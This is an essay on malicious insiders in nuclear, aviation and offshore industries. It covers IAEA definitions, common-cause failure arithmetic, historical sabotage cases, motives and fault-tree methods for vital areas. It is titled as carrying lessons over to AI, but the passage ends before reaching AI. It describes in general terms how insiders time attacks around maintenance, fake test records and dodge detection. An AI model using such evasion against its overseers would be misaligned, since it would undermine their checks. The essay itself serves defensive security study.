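# Malicious Insiders in Nuclear, Aviation and Offshore Systems: How the Industries Defend Against Them, and What Carries Over to AI

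## What is an insider threat, and why do ordinary safety methods miss it?

An insider threat is the danger that someone with legitimate access will deliberately cause harm or help someone else cause it. Nuclear power plants, airlines and offshore oil and gas installations all face this threat because they give individual workers control over equipment whose misuse can kill people. In a reactor, the main danger is loss of cooling. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so pumps have to keep moving water past it, and operators and maintenance technicians can stop those pumps or take them out of service. In an airliner, either pilot can change the flight path within seconds. On a drilling rig, several barriers separate the people on deck from the oil and gas in the rock: a column of heavy drilling fluid, the steel and cement that line the well, and the blowout preventer,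 a stack of large valves that can close the well in an emergency. The driller controls some of these barriers directly, while the rest depend on the people who test and maintain them.

None of these industries can simply take away their workers' power to cause harm, because the workers need the same power to do their jobs. For example, a technician who has to shut down a pump when it overheats can also shut it down when it should be running.

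### Who counts as an insider

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy, defines an insider as a person with authorised access to nuclear material, facilities, activities or sensitive information "who could commit, or facilitate the commission of" a criminal or intentional unauthorised act against them. The definition comes from *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, a guide first published in 2008 and revised in 2020 as number 8-G of the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series. The guide does not bind governments, but it records what the agency's member states regard as good practice.

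Because of the word "could", the definition covers everyone with a badge or a password, honest or not. The IAEA includes vendors, contractors, emergency crews and the regulator's own inspectors as well as employees. It has a separate term, insider adversary, for someone who knowingly commits a malicious act. Almost all insiders are harmless, so any defence against the few adversaries among them also affects everyone else. Apart from the word "nuclear", nothing in the definition is specific to reactors, and it fits a pilot, an aircraft mechanic or a driller just as well.

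An insider has advantages over an intruder, which the IAEA divides into access, authority and knowledge. Access means being able to reach the areas, equipment and computer systems that the job requires, sometimes remotely. Authority is the right to carry out operations and, for some people, to give orders to others. Knowledge ranges from a rough idea of the building to an expert understanding of how the alarms and safety systems work and how to get around them. An insider can do harm without all three. The IAEA's example is a manager at headquarters who rarely enters the plant but has the authority to issue a counterfeit delivery order that sends material elsewhere.

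The agency also sorts insiders by what they are willing to do. An unwitting insider has no bad intent, but an outsider exploits them, for instance through a malicious link in an email that seems to come from a colleague. A passive insider adversary only hands over information. An active, non-violent adversary uses stealth or deceit, perhaps to disable an alarm or open a door for someone else, and will probably stop if they are likely to be identified. An active, violent adversary will use force against other staff. These are planning categories, and the IAEA warns that a non-violent insider can become violent as circumstances change. The categories affect the choice of defence because the prospect of being identified should discourage passive and non-violent adversaries, but gives much less protection against someone who does not expect to survive.

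### Accidents, intent and concealment

Engineers use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against people who mean harm. The same equipment, such as an automatic shutdown system, can serve both purposes because the reactor is in the same condition whether a pump has worn out or someone has disabled it. But a saboteur can choose when to act and plan around inspections, whereas wear happens regardless of the inspection schedule.

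The two aims can also conflict. Safety usually favours quick access for anyone who might need to help, while security favours locked doors and access for only a few people. The IAEA asks plants to design the two together so that neither undermines the other and, where they conflict, to look for the solution with the lowest overall risk to workers and the public. This is hard in practice. Airlines reinforced their cockpit doors against hijackers, and in 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 used such a door to keep the captain out while he flew the aircraft into a mountainside.

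An insider can also do harm without breaking anything, by concealing a failure. They might sign for a test that nobody carried out, or leave a disabled safeguard marked as working.

A simple calculation shows roughly how much harm this can do. Suppose a standby pump, which sits idle until an emergency, develops all its faults while idle, a monthly test finds them, and the pump is broken 1% of the time on average. If a technician sabotages nothing but runs only one test a year and invents the results of the other eleven, the records still look perfect. But faults can now stay hidden for up to twelve months instead of one, and the pump is broken about 11% of the time. With two such pumps and the same technician, the chance that both are broken in an emergency rises from about 1 in 10,000 to more than 1 in 100.

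### Why the reliability arithmetic fails

Safety engineers get most of their protection from redundancy, the practice of installing more equipment than the job needs. Suppose a plant has two pumps, either of which can cool the reactor alone, and each fails one time in 100 when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. A third pump would reduce the chance that all fail to one in a million.

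Real pumps are not fully independent. They may share a power supply or a manufacturing defect, or the same technician may have made the same mistake on both. Engineers call this common-cause failure. The simplest way to count it is the beta factor model, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the regulator of American nuclear plants, sets out in a handbook for risk analysts. The model takes each component's total failure probability, Q, and splits it into an independent part, (1 − β)Q, and a shared part, βQ. It assumes that a shared cause takes out the whole group at once. The chance that two pumps fail together is then:

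βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

With Q at 0.01 and β at 5%, the shared part is 0.0005 and the independent part is about 0.00009, for a total of about 0.00059, or 6 in 10,000. So when one failure in twenty has a shared cause, the pair is about six times as likely to fail as simple multiplication suggests. Adding a third pump lowers the figure only to about 5 in 10,000, because the shared cause can disable all three.

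The calculation changes if one person can reach both pumps. If s is the chance that this person has already disabled them when the reactor needs cooling, the pair fails with a probability of at least s, however reliable the pumps are. Buying more pumps doesn't lower that minimum if the same person can reach those too. With s at 1 in 1,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total probability of failure is about 16 in 10,000. Making each pump ten times more reliable would be expensive and would lower the total only to between 10 and 11 in 10,000. No further spending on pumps would get it below 10 in 10,000. Once the person has disabled the pumps, s equals 1 and the redundancy gives no protection.

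It would be hard to estimate s for the calculation because sabotage of reactor pumps has no record comparable to the one for common-cause failures. For those failures, the NRC's own plant models use a set of "alpha factors", a finer method than the beta factor. Each alpha factor is the share of past failure events in which exactly one, two, three or more components failed together. With sabotage, a decade without incidents may mean only that nobody has tried.

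Risk analysts have mostly dealt with this by leaving sabotage out. Their main tool, probabilistic risk assessment, estimates how often chains of failures would lead to an accident and how bad the result would be. The first large assessment of this kind was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. About ten years later, the NRC reviewed the state of the art and found that analysts had occasionally used the techniques to work out which areas of a plant most needed guarding, but that nobody had ever estimated the risk of sabotage itself, mainly because it was hard to estimate how often the threat would occur.

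Kuritzky (2022), in *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Project*, describes a "full-scope" study of a two-reactor plant that still excludes terrorism and sabotage. The study covers the reactors, spent fuel pools and storage casks, all modes of operation, and all other internal and external hazards, but its results apply only to a plant without saboteurs. Kuritzky suggests that analysts could use the finished model to learn about security-related events. That seems right, because a model of this sort can show what would happen if someone disabled a given set of pumps, although it can't estimate how likely that is.

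Uncertainty alone does not explain the gap. Analysts included earthquakes even though the NRC, in its earlier review, thought that estimates of how often earthquakes would melt a reactor core might reasonably span a factor of 100 to 1,000. I think it matters more that an insider, unlike an earthquake, can choose to act when a pump is out for repair.

The IAEA stresses that insiders can use their access, authority and knowledge to pick the most vulnerable target and the best time to act, including maintenance periods and other abnormal conditions. This undermines the averages in the pump example. If one of the two pumps is out for maintenance three days a year, a random fault in the other has less than a 1% chance of happening then. But an insider who has read the maintenance schedule can act on one of those days, when there is only one pump to disable.

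An insider may also carry out an attack in stages. They may tamper with safety equipment long before any sabotage, or falsify records to hide repeated thefts of material, each too small for instruments to detect. The IAEA also describes an insider who does one thing and then waits to see whether anyone notices. Spread over months in no obvious order, such steps can pass for ordinary faults. The agency therefore wants investigators to look at minor irregularities together, since signals that seem trivial individually may add up to evidence of a malicious act.

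Redundancy still has some value against insiders. The IAEA counts backup equipment, automatic shutdown and automatic valve closure among the features that can delay a saboteur, because they may force the person to defeat several systems in different places. This helps only if no single person can reach all of those systems, which is harder to guarantee when they are on a computer network. The IAEA warns that an insider with privileged access might remotely compromise physically separate equipment at the same time. For example, an administrator whose password works on two pumps could disable both, even if walls between them would stop a fire from spreading.

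### The defences in outline

Security planners therefore assume an adversary with stated abilities and ask whether the defences would stop that adversary, rather than estimating how often an attack will happen. For nuclear plants, the official description of this adversary is called the design basis threat. The IAEA divides the defences into two groups.

Preventive measures come before the act. Some reduce the number of potential adversaries by checking people before they get access and again while they have it. Others reduce opportunity by limiting each person's access, authority and knowledge. Once an act has begun, protective measures detect it, delay it, respond to it and limit the consequences. Many measures both prevent and protect. A log of everyone who enters a room may deter a thief and also help identify one afterwards.

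Four ideas recur in both groups:

- The two-person rule requires two authorised people in a sensitive area, each with a clear view of the other and each qualified to recognise a wrong act. The IAEA considers it effective only while the pair stay alert, and advises managers to rotate partners, since long friendship can breed complacency.
- Separation of duties divides work so that no one person has enough access, authority and knowledge to carry out a malicious act alone.
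- Least privilege applies the same thinking to computers: each user gets only the permissions that the job requires.
- Defence in depth means several layers of different measures, so that an insider who gets past one still faces the next.

The first two are meant to restore among people the independence that a single insider destroys among machines. If an act needs two people, one adversary can't carry it out alone. But people, like pumps, are not fully independent, because one person can recruit, deceive or threaten another. Collusion, where two or more people cooperate in a malicious act, is the human counterpart of a common-cause failure. The IAEA concedes that planners struggle to write enough scenarios for it because a plant contains so many combinations of insiders.

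Defence in depth has a similar weakness. A system with five layers of protection against intruders may have only two against an employee whose badge opens the first three.

The two groups also differ in how well they can be tested. A plant can stage an exercise to check whether the alarm sounds and time how quickly guards arrive, so the IAEA says the likelihood of detection and the speed of response can often be quantified, but that preventive measures are hard to evaluate in numbers. An operator can check that staff follow the vetting procedure, but cannot directly count the attacks that vetting prevented.

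## How often do insiders attack, and who are they?

No industry has a reliable figure for how often insiders attack. The evidence for nuclear plants consists of some old official counts of suspicious damage and a handful of well-documented cases. Airlines have accident reports, several of them disputed, and almost nothing is public about offshore installations. Researchers have tried to make up for the missing data by studying thefts from banks, museums and similar places, but these are better evidence about thieves than about saboteurs.

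### Nuclear plants

The best-known count comes from an NRC study, which identified 32 possibly deliberate damaging acts at 24 operating reactors and construction sites in the United States between 1974 and 1980. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, take the figure from a 1983 newspaper report and add that insiders were the suspects in most of the cases. Intent is uncertain because a tired operator can leave a valve in the wrong position just as a saboteur can.

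Congress's audit office, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), used a different NRC list in *Additional Improvements Needed In Physical Security At Nuclear Powerplants* (1983) and counted 510 security events at nuclear plants from 1976 to June 1982. Of these, 346 were bomb threats, only three of which involved an actual device. Another 31 were vandalism and seven were arson. None of the 510 events was a successful act of radiological sabotage, meaning deliberate damage that could release enough radioactive material to endanger the public.

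GAO was more worried by 11 possibly deliberate acts against equipment in vital areas, the locked parts of a plant that hold its safety equipment. Employees apparently committed all of them, one in 1980, four in 1981 and six in 1982. The acts included cutting cables, closing water valves on an emergency system and tampering with a backup diesel generator. The NRC considered only one of the 11 serious enough to report to Congress.

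These counts don't agree well and can't be added together. GAO's table lists 16 acts of vandalism and three of arson for 1976 to 1980. The other count, which began two years earlier, lists 32 damaging acts. The rise from one act a year to six could be due to more sabotage or just to more attention to it.

NRC's *Information Notice No. 83-27* (1983) describes an incident in which one closed valve may have disabled all of a plant's high-head safety injection pumps, which force cooling water into the reactor in an emergency. At about one in the morning, an operator on a routine tour found the valve closed in the pipe that supplied all the pumps. The chain and padlock that held it open were missing. Staff had last confirmed it open at about 4:30 the previous afternoon, so the pumps may have been useless for more than eight hours. The FBI investigated what appears to be the same incident, at a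 plant run by Duquesne Light Company, but nobody proved a motive. The NRC told the company that its prompt response had restored the safety margin.

Three later or foreign cases come up in almost every discussion of nuclear insiders:

- **Koeberg, South Africa, 1982.** Rodney Wilkinson, a contractor, stole the plant's blueprints and took them to the African National Congress, which was fighting the apartheid government. It encouraged and trained him to carry out the attack himself. He returned in a second temporary job and set off explosives on the reactor's steel pressure vessel head. The plant had not yet started operating.
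- **San Onofre, California, 2012.** Workers found engine coolant in the oil system of a diesel generator that supplied emergency power. The generator would have failed if the plant had needed it, although the reactors were shut down at the time. The owner's investigation found "evidence of potential tampering", which is weaker than a finding of sabotage.
- **Doel 4, Belgium, 2014.** Someone drained the lubricating oil from the steam turbine, which then overheated. Published estimates put the damage at more than $100 million, and the plant was out of service for about four months. The turbine is not part of the reactor's cooling system, and no radioactive material escaped.

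The Doel saboteur was still unidentified in 2020, when Camp and Williams reviewed the case in *A New Approach to Insider Threat Mitigation*. They mention a possible link to Islamic extremists, but the evidence is weak because it concerns another Belgian nuclear site. Police had found video footage of that site in the flat of a suspect connected to the Paris attacks. Investigators also discovered that a man with clearance for Doel's vital areas had left almost two years earlier to fight for the Islamic State. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Scenarios of Insider Threats to Japan's Nuclear Facilities and Materials*, he had nothing to do with the sabotage, but his clearance raised serious questions about Belgian screening.

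The lack of a successful radiological attack in the American figures is only weak evidence that the risk is low. By a statistical rule of thumb, if an event has not happened in n trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The United States had roughly 70 reactors in operation between 1976 and mid-1982, or about 450 reactor-years. A clean record over that period rules out only rates above about one attack in 150 reactor-years, which for 70 reactors is about one every two years. More years without an attack lower this limit, but only if the threat stays the same, and a new political conflict or a bitter strike could change it quickly.

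### Pilots and offshore workers

Aviation has better evidence about individual cases because investigators can usually recover the flight recorders. Official investigations attributed the crashes of LAM Mozambique Airlines flight 470 in 2013 and Germanwings flight 9525 in 2015 to a pilot's deliberate actions. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) attributed the loss of EgyptAir flight 990 in 1999 to the relief first officer's control inputs. It did not determine why he made them, and Egypt rejected the finding.

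Published rates of pilot suicide mostly describe small aircraft. Researchers at the US Federal Aviation Administration counted only crashes that the NTSB had ruled suicides, which leaves out any suicide that looked like an accident. They found 16 among 3,648 fatal accidents from 1993 to 2002 (0.44%) and 8 among 2,758 from 2003 to 2012 (0.29%). Most fatal accidents in the United States involve private flying, so these percentages can't be applied to airlines.

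For airlines, any total depends on what one does with four disputed or unexplained flights:

| Flight | Dead or missing | Official findings |
|---|---:|---|
| SilkAir 185, Indonesia, 1997 | 104 | Indonesia's investigators could not determine the cause. The NTSB disagreed and thought intentional control inputs, most likely by the captain, fitted the evidence better. |
| Malaysia Airlines 370, 2014 | 239 | Malaysia's 2018 report gives no cause. Investigators could not rule out interference by a third party. |
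| China Eastern 5735, 2022 | 132 | In its March 2024 update, China's regulator reported no fault in the aircraft before take-off or in the crew's qualifications, and named no cause. |
| Air India 171, 2025 | 260 | India's preliminary report of July 2025 records that both engine fuel switches moved to "cutoff" about a second apart. One pilot asked the other why he had done it, and the other denied it. Investigators did not say who moved the switches or why. |

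SilkAir is the only case in which one of these official findings attributed intent, and investigators from two countries disagreed about it. In the four cases, 735 people died or disappeared, so the death count depends heavily on whether it includes these cases.

There are too few public cases of insider attacks on offshore installations to estimate how often they happen. In one case that reached an American court, a contractor disabled a leak-detection system at Pacific Energy Resources, a company with platforms off California. The small number of public cases is weak evidence that attacks are rare. A bombing or an airliner crash is hard to keep quiet, but an operator who catches a worker faking a valve test can dismiss the person without telling anyone outside the company. If nobody catches the worker and the valve later fails, the failure may be recorded as poor maintenance.

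### What crimes elsewhere can add

Because there were so few nuclear cases to study, the US Department of Energy paid for research on insiders who had robbed or damaged other organisations. *Insider Crime*, a RAND Corporation report (Hoffman, Meyer and colleagues, 1990), examined 62 crimes, including thefts from banks, museums, airlines, post offices and armoured-car companies. Only some of the targets had guards. Two of the crimes took place at commercial nuclear plants, where a pair of employees damaged fuel and a maintenance worker set fire to a wooden shack about 100 feet from the reactor.

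The most quoted finding is that guards committed 41% of the crimes at guarded targets. This figure doesn't measure how dishonest guards are, because many of the targets were armoured-car companies, where guards make up much of the workforce, and the researchers didn't know how many guards the companies employed in total. The finding does support Bunn and Sagan's narrower point that hiring more guards does not automatically improve security. Each new guard can also open doors, switch off alarms and enter places that other employees can't.

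Hoffman and colleagues sorted the crimes by who took part:

| | Insiders with outsiders | Insiders only | Lone insider |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Crimes | 32 | 12 | 18 |
| Share of crimes that went on over a period | 31% | 83% | 44% |
| Crimes helped by a weakness in security | 17 | 9 | 12 |

Bunn and Sagan cite the same database when they say that insider conspiracies made up about 10% of the crimes, but the RAND figures don't support that number. Conspiracies among insiders alone accounted for 12 of the 62 crimes, or 19%. In eight more cases, several insiders worked with outsiders, so 20 of the 62 crimes, or 32%, involved more than one insider. The sample was hand-picked, so these shares can't be used to estimate how often insiders conspire at nuclear plants, but they make it hard to treat conspiracy as a remote possibility. Bunn and Sagan describe a survey of nuclear security experts in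 which most considered a single insider a highly credible threat and none said the same of several insiders working together. They also point to a group at a Russian nuclear weapons facility that tried in 1998 to steal 18.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, potentially enough for a bomb.

Most of the 62 crimes were simple. Hoffman and colleagues judged only 29% to be well planned, and in 38 cases the insider exploited a security gap, most often poor supervision. Ten of the thefts with outside help took place in front of other employees, who suspected nothing because the thief was doing an ordinary part of the job. Insiders who conspired only with each other tended to steal small amounts over months or years. These thefts may be a better comparison than an armed robbery for hiding faults or false test results, because they show how long a group can keep up a routine deception when its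 members include the people who are supposed to check.

There is no convincing profile of the typical insider. About half of those in the RAND sample whose age was known were under 30, and 54% of those with a known employment history had worked for the organisation for three years or less. Without the same figures for their honest colleagues, nobody can tell whether young or new employees were more likely to steal. A trade-journal article, *Nuclear plant security*, also describes likely saboteurs as disgruntled or vengeful employees with less than two years' service who act on impulse. But an earlier NRC study of insider crime found that more than half of the conspirators had been with their employer for six to ten years.

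### Motives

Most recorded thefts were motivated by money. It was the main motive in nearly all of the RAND crimes involving more than one person, and in 12 of the 18 committed by lone insiders. Camp and Williams reviewed seven public insider cases at nuclear and radiological facilities and found financial motives in five, three of them connected with the economic collapse after the Soviet Union ended. The sums were often small. Leonid Smirnov, who stole highly enriched uranium from a Russian plant a little at a time, wanted a new stove and refrigerator. The other two cases, Koeberg and Doel 4, were sabotage. Saboteurs may act for different reasons and show none of the warning signs of a thief, who needs a buyer and usually hopes to keep the theft secret.

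The NRC believed that the people behind GAO's 11 incidents at American nuclear plants were disgruntled employees or were retaliating during labour disputes. Four of the incidents happened at one plant during a contract dispute in 1982. At the Salem plant in New Jersey, someone cut phone lines and committed other vandalism about two months before a suspicious incident in September 1980. An investigator told the NRC that he suspected union problems but did not think the incident met the legal test of intent to commit sabotage against the United States. Much of the evidence that grievances were the motive is based on timing, without a confession. Carnegie Mellon University's research on computer sabotage, where the culprits were known, also found that most attacks followed a dismissal, dispute or other bad experience at work.

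Bunn and Sagan think that many nuclear incidents, including those at San Onofre and Koeberg, were meant to send a message to management. This is plausible for San Onofre but fits Koeberg poorly, because Wilkinson was working with a political movement against the South African state. His case is the clearest example of an ideological insider at a nuclear plant.

Some ideological insiders want to draw attention to danger. NZPA-Reuter's *F.B.I. suspects attempt to sabotage N-plant* reports that in 1979, inspectors at the Surry plant in Virginia found a caustic substance on 62 of 64 new fuel elements, which were not yet radioactive. This appears to be the fuel-damage case in the RAND sample, in which two former Navy men damaged the fuel and then held a press conference about what they saw as poor security. The risk of being identified may not deter such people, since they plan to come forward.

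Ideology and money can also motivate the same insider. Insiders helped two extremist groups, the white supremacist Order and the Puerto Rican separatist Los Macheteros, rob armoured-car companies. These insiders had ties to the groups' causes, and the groups also promised them a share of the money. Hoffman and colleagues infer that terrorists might be able to buy an insider's help, though they expect ideology to play a larger part in a nuclear attack than it did in their sample.

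Coercion does not appear as a motive in the RAND sample, but it can succeed where other motives would not. In 2004, thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, where opening the vault required two managers. The thieves kidnapped the families of two managers and forced both managers to help. Prosecutors later accused one of the managers of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him. The two-person rule did not protect the bank from outsiders who could threaten both managers.

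Mental illness is the best-supported motive in aviation but one of the least supported elsewhere. French investigators linked the Germanwings crash to the co-pilot's mental disorder. In the RAND sample, Hoffman and colleagues attributed only two of the 18 lone crimes to emotional disturbance, and they inferred motives from newspaper accounts and the opinions of security directors. These sources are also likely to miss a second motive. For example, a man who steals millions may also resent his employer, but people may not ask about that once money explains the crime.

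In some cases the motive is unknown. When water pressure dropped suddenly in an unfinished reactor at Palo Verde in 1985, investigators recovered fingerprints from a control panel. *Attempt to Damage Arizona Nuclear Plant Suspected*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that an NRC spokesman said the incident looked like the work of somebody who knew what they were doing, but he would not guess at the motive.

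### Why the record is incomplete

Nuclear operators routinely share reports of accidents and equipment failures through the IAEA and the World Association of Nuclear Operators. Bunn and Sagan wrote in 2014 that no comparable system existed for security incidents. Secrecy has some justification, since a detailed account of how an employee got past an alarm could help another do the same. But it also keeps security managers from learning that another plant has already had the same problem, and makes it easier to believe that such incidents only happen elsewhere.

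Even within one organisation, the records may not be comparable. International Energy Associates' *Insider adversary study for the Office of Safeguards and Security*, prepared for the US Department of Energy, found that the department's offices, facilities and contractors had different reporting standards and kept their files for different periods. A site with many recorded incidents may simply have reported more of them or kept its files longer.

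The RAND researchers started with 97 crimes, but more than a third never reached the analysis. They dropped 22, mostly because the public record was too thin or the case was unsolved, and lost another 13 because the organisations would not cooperate. Most of the refusals came from banks and armoured-car companies, which seemed to fear bad publicity or financial harm. Hoffman and colleagues report that most insider crimes needed little planning, but the perpetrators in their sample had mostly been caught, and the unsolved cases they dropped may well have included the most careful insiders.

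## How do engineers work out what a malicious insider could do?

Nuclear engineers start from the harm they want to prevent and work backwards. They find the combinations of equipment that an adversary would have to disable to release radioactive material, and check which workers could reach every item in one of those combinations. The result depends on how well they have described the adversary. Aircraft designers do a similar analysis, but certification rules do not require them to consider a pilot who wants to crash.

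### Describing the adversary

The national government sets the design basis threat, which can cover insiders as well as outsiders. In some countries, the operator then writes attack scenarios based on it and designs defences to defeat them. In others, the regulator writes the scenarios and turns them into specific requirements. The IAEA describes both approaches in Nuclear Security Series guide 48-T (2024), which replaced the agency's *Identification of Vital Areas at Nuclear Facilities* (2013).

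The NRC has had design basis threats in its regulations since 1979. The current public wording is in *Purpose and scope* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. Most of it describes outside attackers who have military training, are willing to die, and may arrive in several groups through different entrances with automatic weapons and explosives. They may also have an insider's help, ranging from supplying information to disabling alarms and joining the attack.

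In its public text, the NRC describes an insider who acts without outsiders only as "an internal threat", without stating how many insiders there might be, what they know or whether they would use force. It gives plants more detail in unpublished documents, so the public cannot check whether a plant has to plan for two insiders working together.

A poor description of the threat can undermine expensive defences. In 1984, after death threats against Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi, officials posted extra guards at her residence. Two of her guards, one a long-serving favourite and the other a recent addition, then conspired to kill her. Bunn and Sagan quote the officer in charge of her security, who admitted that the changes were meant to stop an attack from outside and that nobody had foreseen one from within the house.

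### What could cause a release

The operator next works out whether the plant holds enough radioactive material to cause harm above a limit set by the government. At this stage, the IAEA wants analysts to ignore every lock, guard and safety system and assume that the sabotage succeeds. If the harm would still be below the limit, the analysis can stop.

Analysts list the ways someone could cause harm. Direct sabotage uses energy from outside the material, such as an explosion, to scatter radioactive material. Indirect sabotage uses energy already in the material, for example by stopping the cooling so that the fuel overheats. An insider may find indirect sabotage easier because it doesn't always require explosives or access to the fuel.

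The plant's safety systems can't handle some events on the list, such as a broken pipe that loses water faster than the pumps can replace it. Other events would be manageable if the safety systems worked, so analysts combine these events with the loss of those systems.

Much of this information comes from existing safety studies, but security analysts can't simply copy it. Safety studies leave out some combinations of failures that would almost never happen by chance but that one person could cause deliberately. The IAEA also tells analysts to assume that power from the public grid is unavailable, since an attacker could cut it without entering the plant. So if a radioactive release would require the loss of both the grid and the emergency generators, analysts assume a saboteur only has to disable the generators.

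Safety studies often assume that operators will respond correctly to a fault, for example by starting a backup pump by hand. That assumption is weak if an operator may be the saboteur. The IAEA asks analysts to identify every such action and decide whether to rely on it.

The NRC's new rules for plants licensed under Part 53 of its regulations set stricter conditions (eCFR, *Security Requirements at Commercial Nuclear Plants*, 2026). An operator can count a preventive action only if there is enough time to take it, the equipment is in place, trained staff have an approved procedure, and the adversary cannot interfere. The last condition is hard to guarantee when the adversary might be working the same shift.

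### The smallest combinations

Analysts organise the results in a fault tree, a diagram with the release at the top and individual component failures at the bottom. Branches meet at "and" gates, where every event below must happen, or "or" gates, where any one event is enough. Analysts then simplify the tree with Boolean algebra to list the smallest combinations of failures that would cause the release, called minimal cut sets.

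For example, suppose a reactor has two cooling pumps, A and B, and two emergency generators, C and D. One pump and one generator are enough to keep the fuel cool, and the grid is already down. Then:

release = (A and B) or (C and D)

A worker who can reach only A and C can't cause a release alone, because the other pump and the other generator still work. A worker who can reach both A and B can cause one. Engineers therefore need to check which machines each person can reach, not just how many.

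To prevent a release, the plant has to protect at least one item from each set. It could choose A and C, A and D, B and C, or B and D. If nobody can disable A or C, for example, one pump and one generator will always be available.

But a lock protects a pump only from people who don't have the key. Suppose the plant locks the rooms containing A and C and leaves B and D open to everyone on site. An intruder who can't get through either lock cannot complete a set, but a technician with a key to A's room can, because B is open. The cheapest arrangement of locks against intruders may therefore let a trusted worker with a single key cause a release.

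To stop a lone insider, the plant has to make sure nobody has unsupervised access to every item in a set. It could lock B as well and give that key to different people, or require a second person to be present whenever anyone enters the room containing A.

Maintenance changes the result again. If pump B is out for repair, a saboteur only needs to disable A:

| Worker can reach | Everything working | Pump B out for repair |
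|---|---|---|
| A and C | Cannot cause a release | Can cause a release |
| A and B | Can cause a release | Can cause a release |
| B and D | Cannot cause a release | Cannot cause a release |

The IAEA wants operators to repeat the analysis for each condition of the plant, including repairs and maintenance outages. Alternatively, they can protect the plant for one condition that is demanding enough to cover all the others.

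### From equipment to vital areas

Plants can't build a separate barrier around every valve and cable, so analysts replace each component in the tree with the room from which someone could disable it. The IAEA illustrates this with a fictional plant in which 12 harmful actions are possible from seven locations. One of the plant's safety systems has two separate lines of equipment, either of which would be enough on its own. But someone could disable both from the same room, so the second line adds no protection against anyone who can get into it.

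In this plant, three combinations of rooms would allow a saboteur to cause a serious release. The operator can block all three in six minimal ways, some of which require protecting only two rooms. It compares these options by cost, effectiveness, how hard they are to put in place and how much they would interfere with safety and normal work. The rooms in the chosen option become the vital areas.

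A nuclear power plant has a few hundred items on its list of equipment needed for a safe shutdown. Under the eCFR's *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors*, American operators must keep vital equipment inside vital areas, normally behind at least two physical barriers. The control room, the spent fuel pool and the central alarm station always count as vital areas.

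More barriers may do little against someone who is allowed through them, so plant layout matters more when defending against insiders. The IAEA recommends putting backup equipment in a different vital area from the equipment it backs up. It also suggests moving equipment that has no safety role out of vital areas, which can greatly reduce how many people need to enter them.

The rooms a person can enter are a poor guide to what they can do through a computer network. The IAEA's guide 48-T covers cyberattacks only where they support a physical attack, and separate IAEA guidance covers other computer sabotage. The NRC requires operators to consider cyberattacks when they identify their target sets, its term for the groups of equipment that an attacker would have to disable. One way to include cyberattacks would be to treat each computer account as a room that contains every machine the account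 can control. The analysis would then show which administrators can reach both A and B.

Under the new Part 53 rules, the analysis can also determine whether a plant needs some of its insider defences. According to the eCFR, a plant has no "achievable" target sets if, roughly, the assumed adversary could not cause a release above the dose limits. If the operator can show this without relying on guards, alarms or human action, the plant is exempt from the rest of that section of the rules, including the requirement for an insider mitigation programme.

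This gives designers a reason to build reactors that stay safe without anyone's help, which would be a better defence than trying to spot every bad employee. However, the exemption is only as sound as the fault tree and the assumed adversary. If analysts miss a combination of events that an insider could cause, the plant may have an undiscovered weakness and fewer defences against the people able to exploit it.

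### Matching insiders with targets

Once analysts know the targets, the IAEA recommends that they pair each one with a defined insider, such as a control room operator who avoids violence or a contractor willing to use it. For each pair, analysts write down what the insider would have to do, where, and which defences they would meet. They also consider how the insider's access, authority and knowledge could help them avoid those defences.

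Insiders can attack the same target in different ways. A maintenance worker might need a reason to be in the pump room, while a supervisor could send someone else there with a false instruction. The IAEA therefore wants sabotage scenarios to include people without direct access to the equipment. It also asks analysts to consider emergencies, because an evacuation may remove the colleagues who would normally notice a problem. Exit searches can stop a thief but do little against a saboteur, who doesn't need to take anything out.

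Public test results mostly concern attacks from outside. Since 2005, US law has required the NRC to hold exercises at each nuclear power plant at least once every three years, in which mock attackers from outside try to reach the vital equipment and simulate its destruction. The Congressional Research Service (2012) reports 136 of these inspections up to 2010, usually with three mock attacks each. The attackers "destroyed" a complete target set in 10 of the roughly 400 attacks, or about 2.5%, and the plants promptly added security measures. This result is evidence of how well fences and guards work, but not of whether the same plants would stop a technician who enters the pump room every day.

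### The chance of catching someone

Analysts can draw an intruder's path from the fence to the target and add up the time it takes. If the intruder needs eight more minutes when the alarm sounds and guards arrive in five, the guards should be able to stop the attack. The IAEA cautions that a path or timeline "may or may not be relevant" for an insider, who can spread the necessary actions over a long period and does not have to do them in a predictable order.

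Analysts can still estimate the chance of detection at each step. Suppose an act of sabotage has three steps, with detection chances of 30%, 30% and 50%. If these are independent, the chance that the insider completes all three unnoticed is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.245, so the chance of detecting at least one step is about 76%.

The 76% estimate is probably too high, because the three figures behind it are averages and the insider can choose when to act. Suppose all three steps depend on the same alert supervisor, who works half the shifts. When the supervisor is there, the chances of detection are 60%, 60% and 100%. When a less careful colleague is in charge, they are all zero. The averages are still 30%, 30% and 50%, but the overall chance of detection on a randomly chosen shift is 50%, and an insider who has seen the rota can reduce it to zero by choosing a shift when the supervisor is away.

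The order of the steps also matters, because an insider may be able to start with a step that looks like an ordinary mistake and stop if anyone asks about it. The plant has then detected the step without learning that it was part of an attack, and the insider can try again later. The IAEA counts a non-violent insider as neutralised only when someone has identified them, so an alarm is only a partial success if staff repair a valve and ask no further questions.

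Waiting has risks for the insider too. A pump disabled in March may fail its April test, and the plant can repair it before anything happens to the second pump. If someone has a 10% chance of finding the damage each week, the chance that it is found within ten weeks is about 65%. Frequent tests at unpredictable times therefore make a slow attack harder, as long as the insider doesn't carry out the tests.

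### Several insiders

Collusion greatly increases the number of cases an analyst has to check. A plant with 500 badge holders has 500 possible lone insiders, 124,750 possible pairs and more than 20 million possible groups of three. Grouping people by job helps, but even 20 types of job give 210 kinds of pair, including pairs of people who do the same job, and the analyst has to check each kind against every target.

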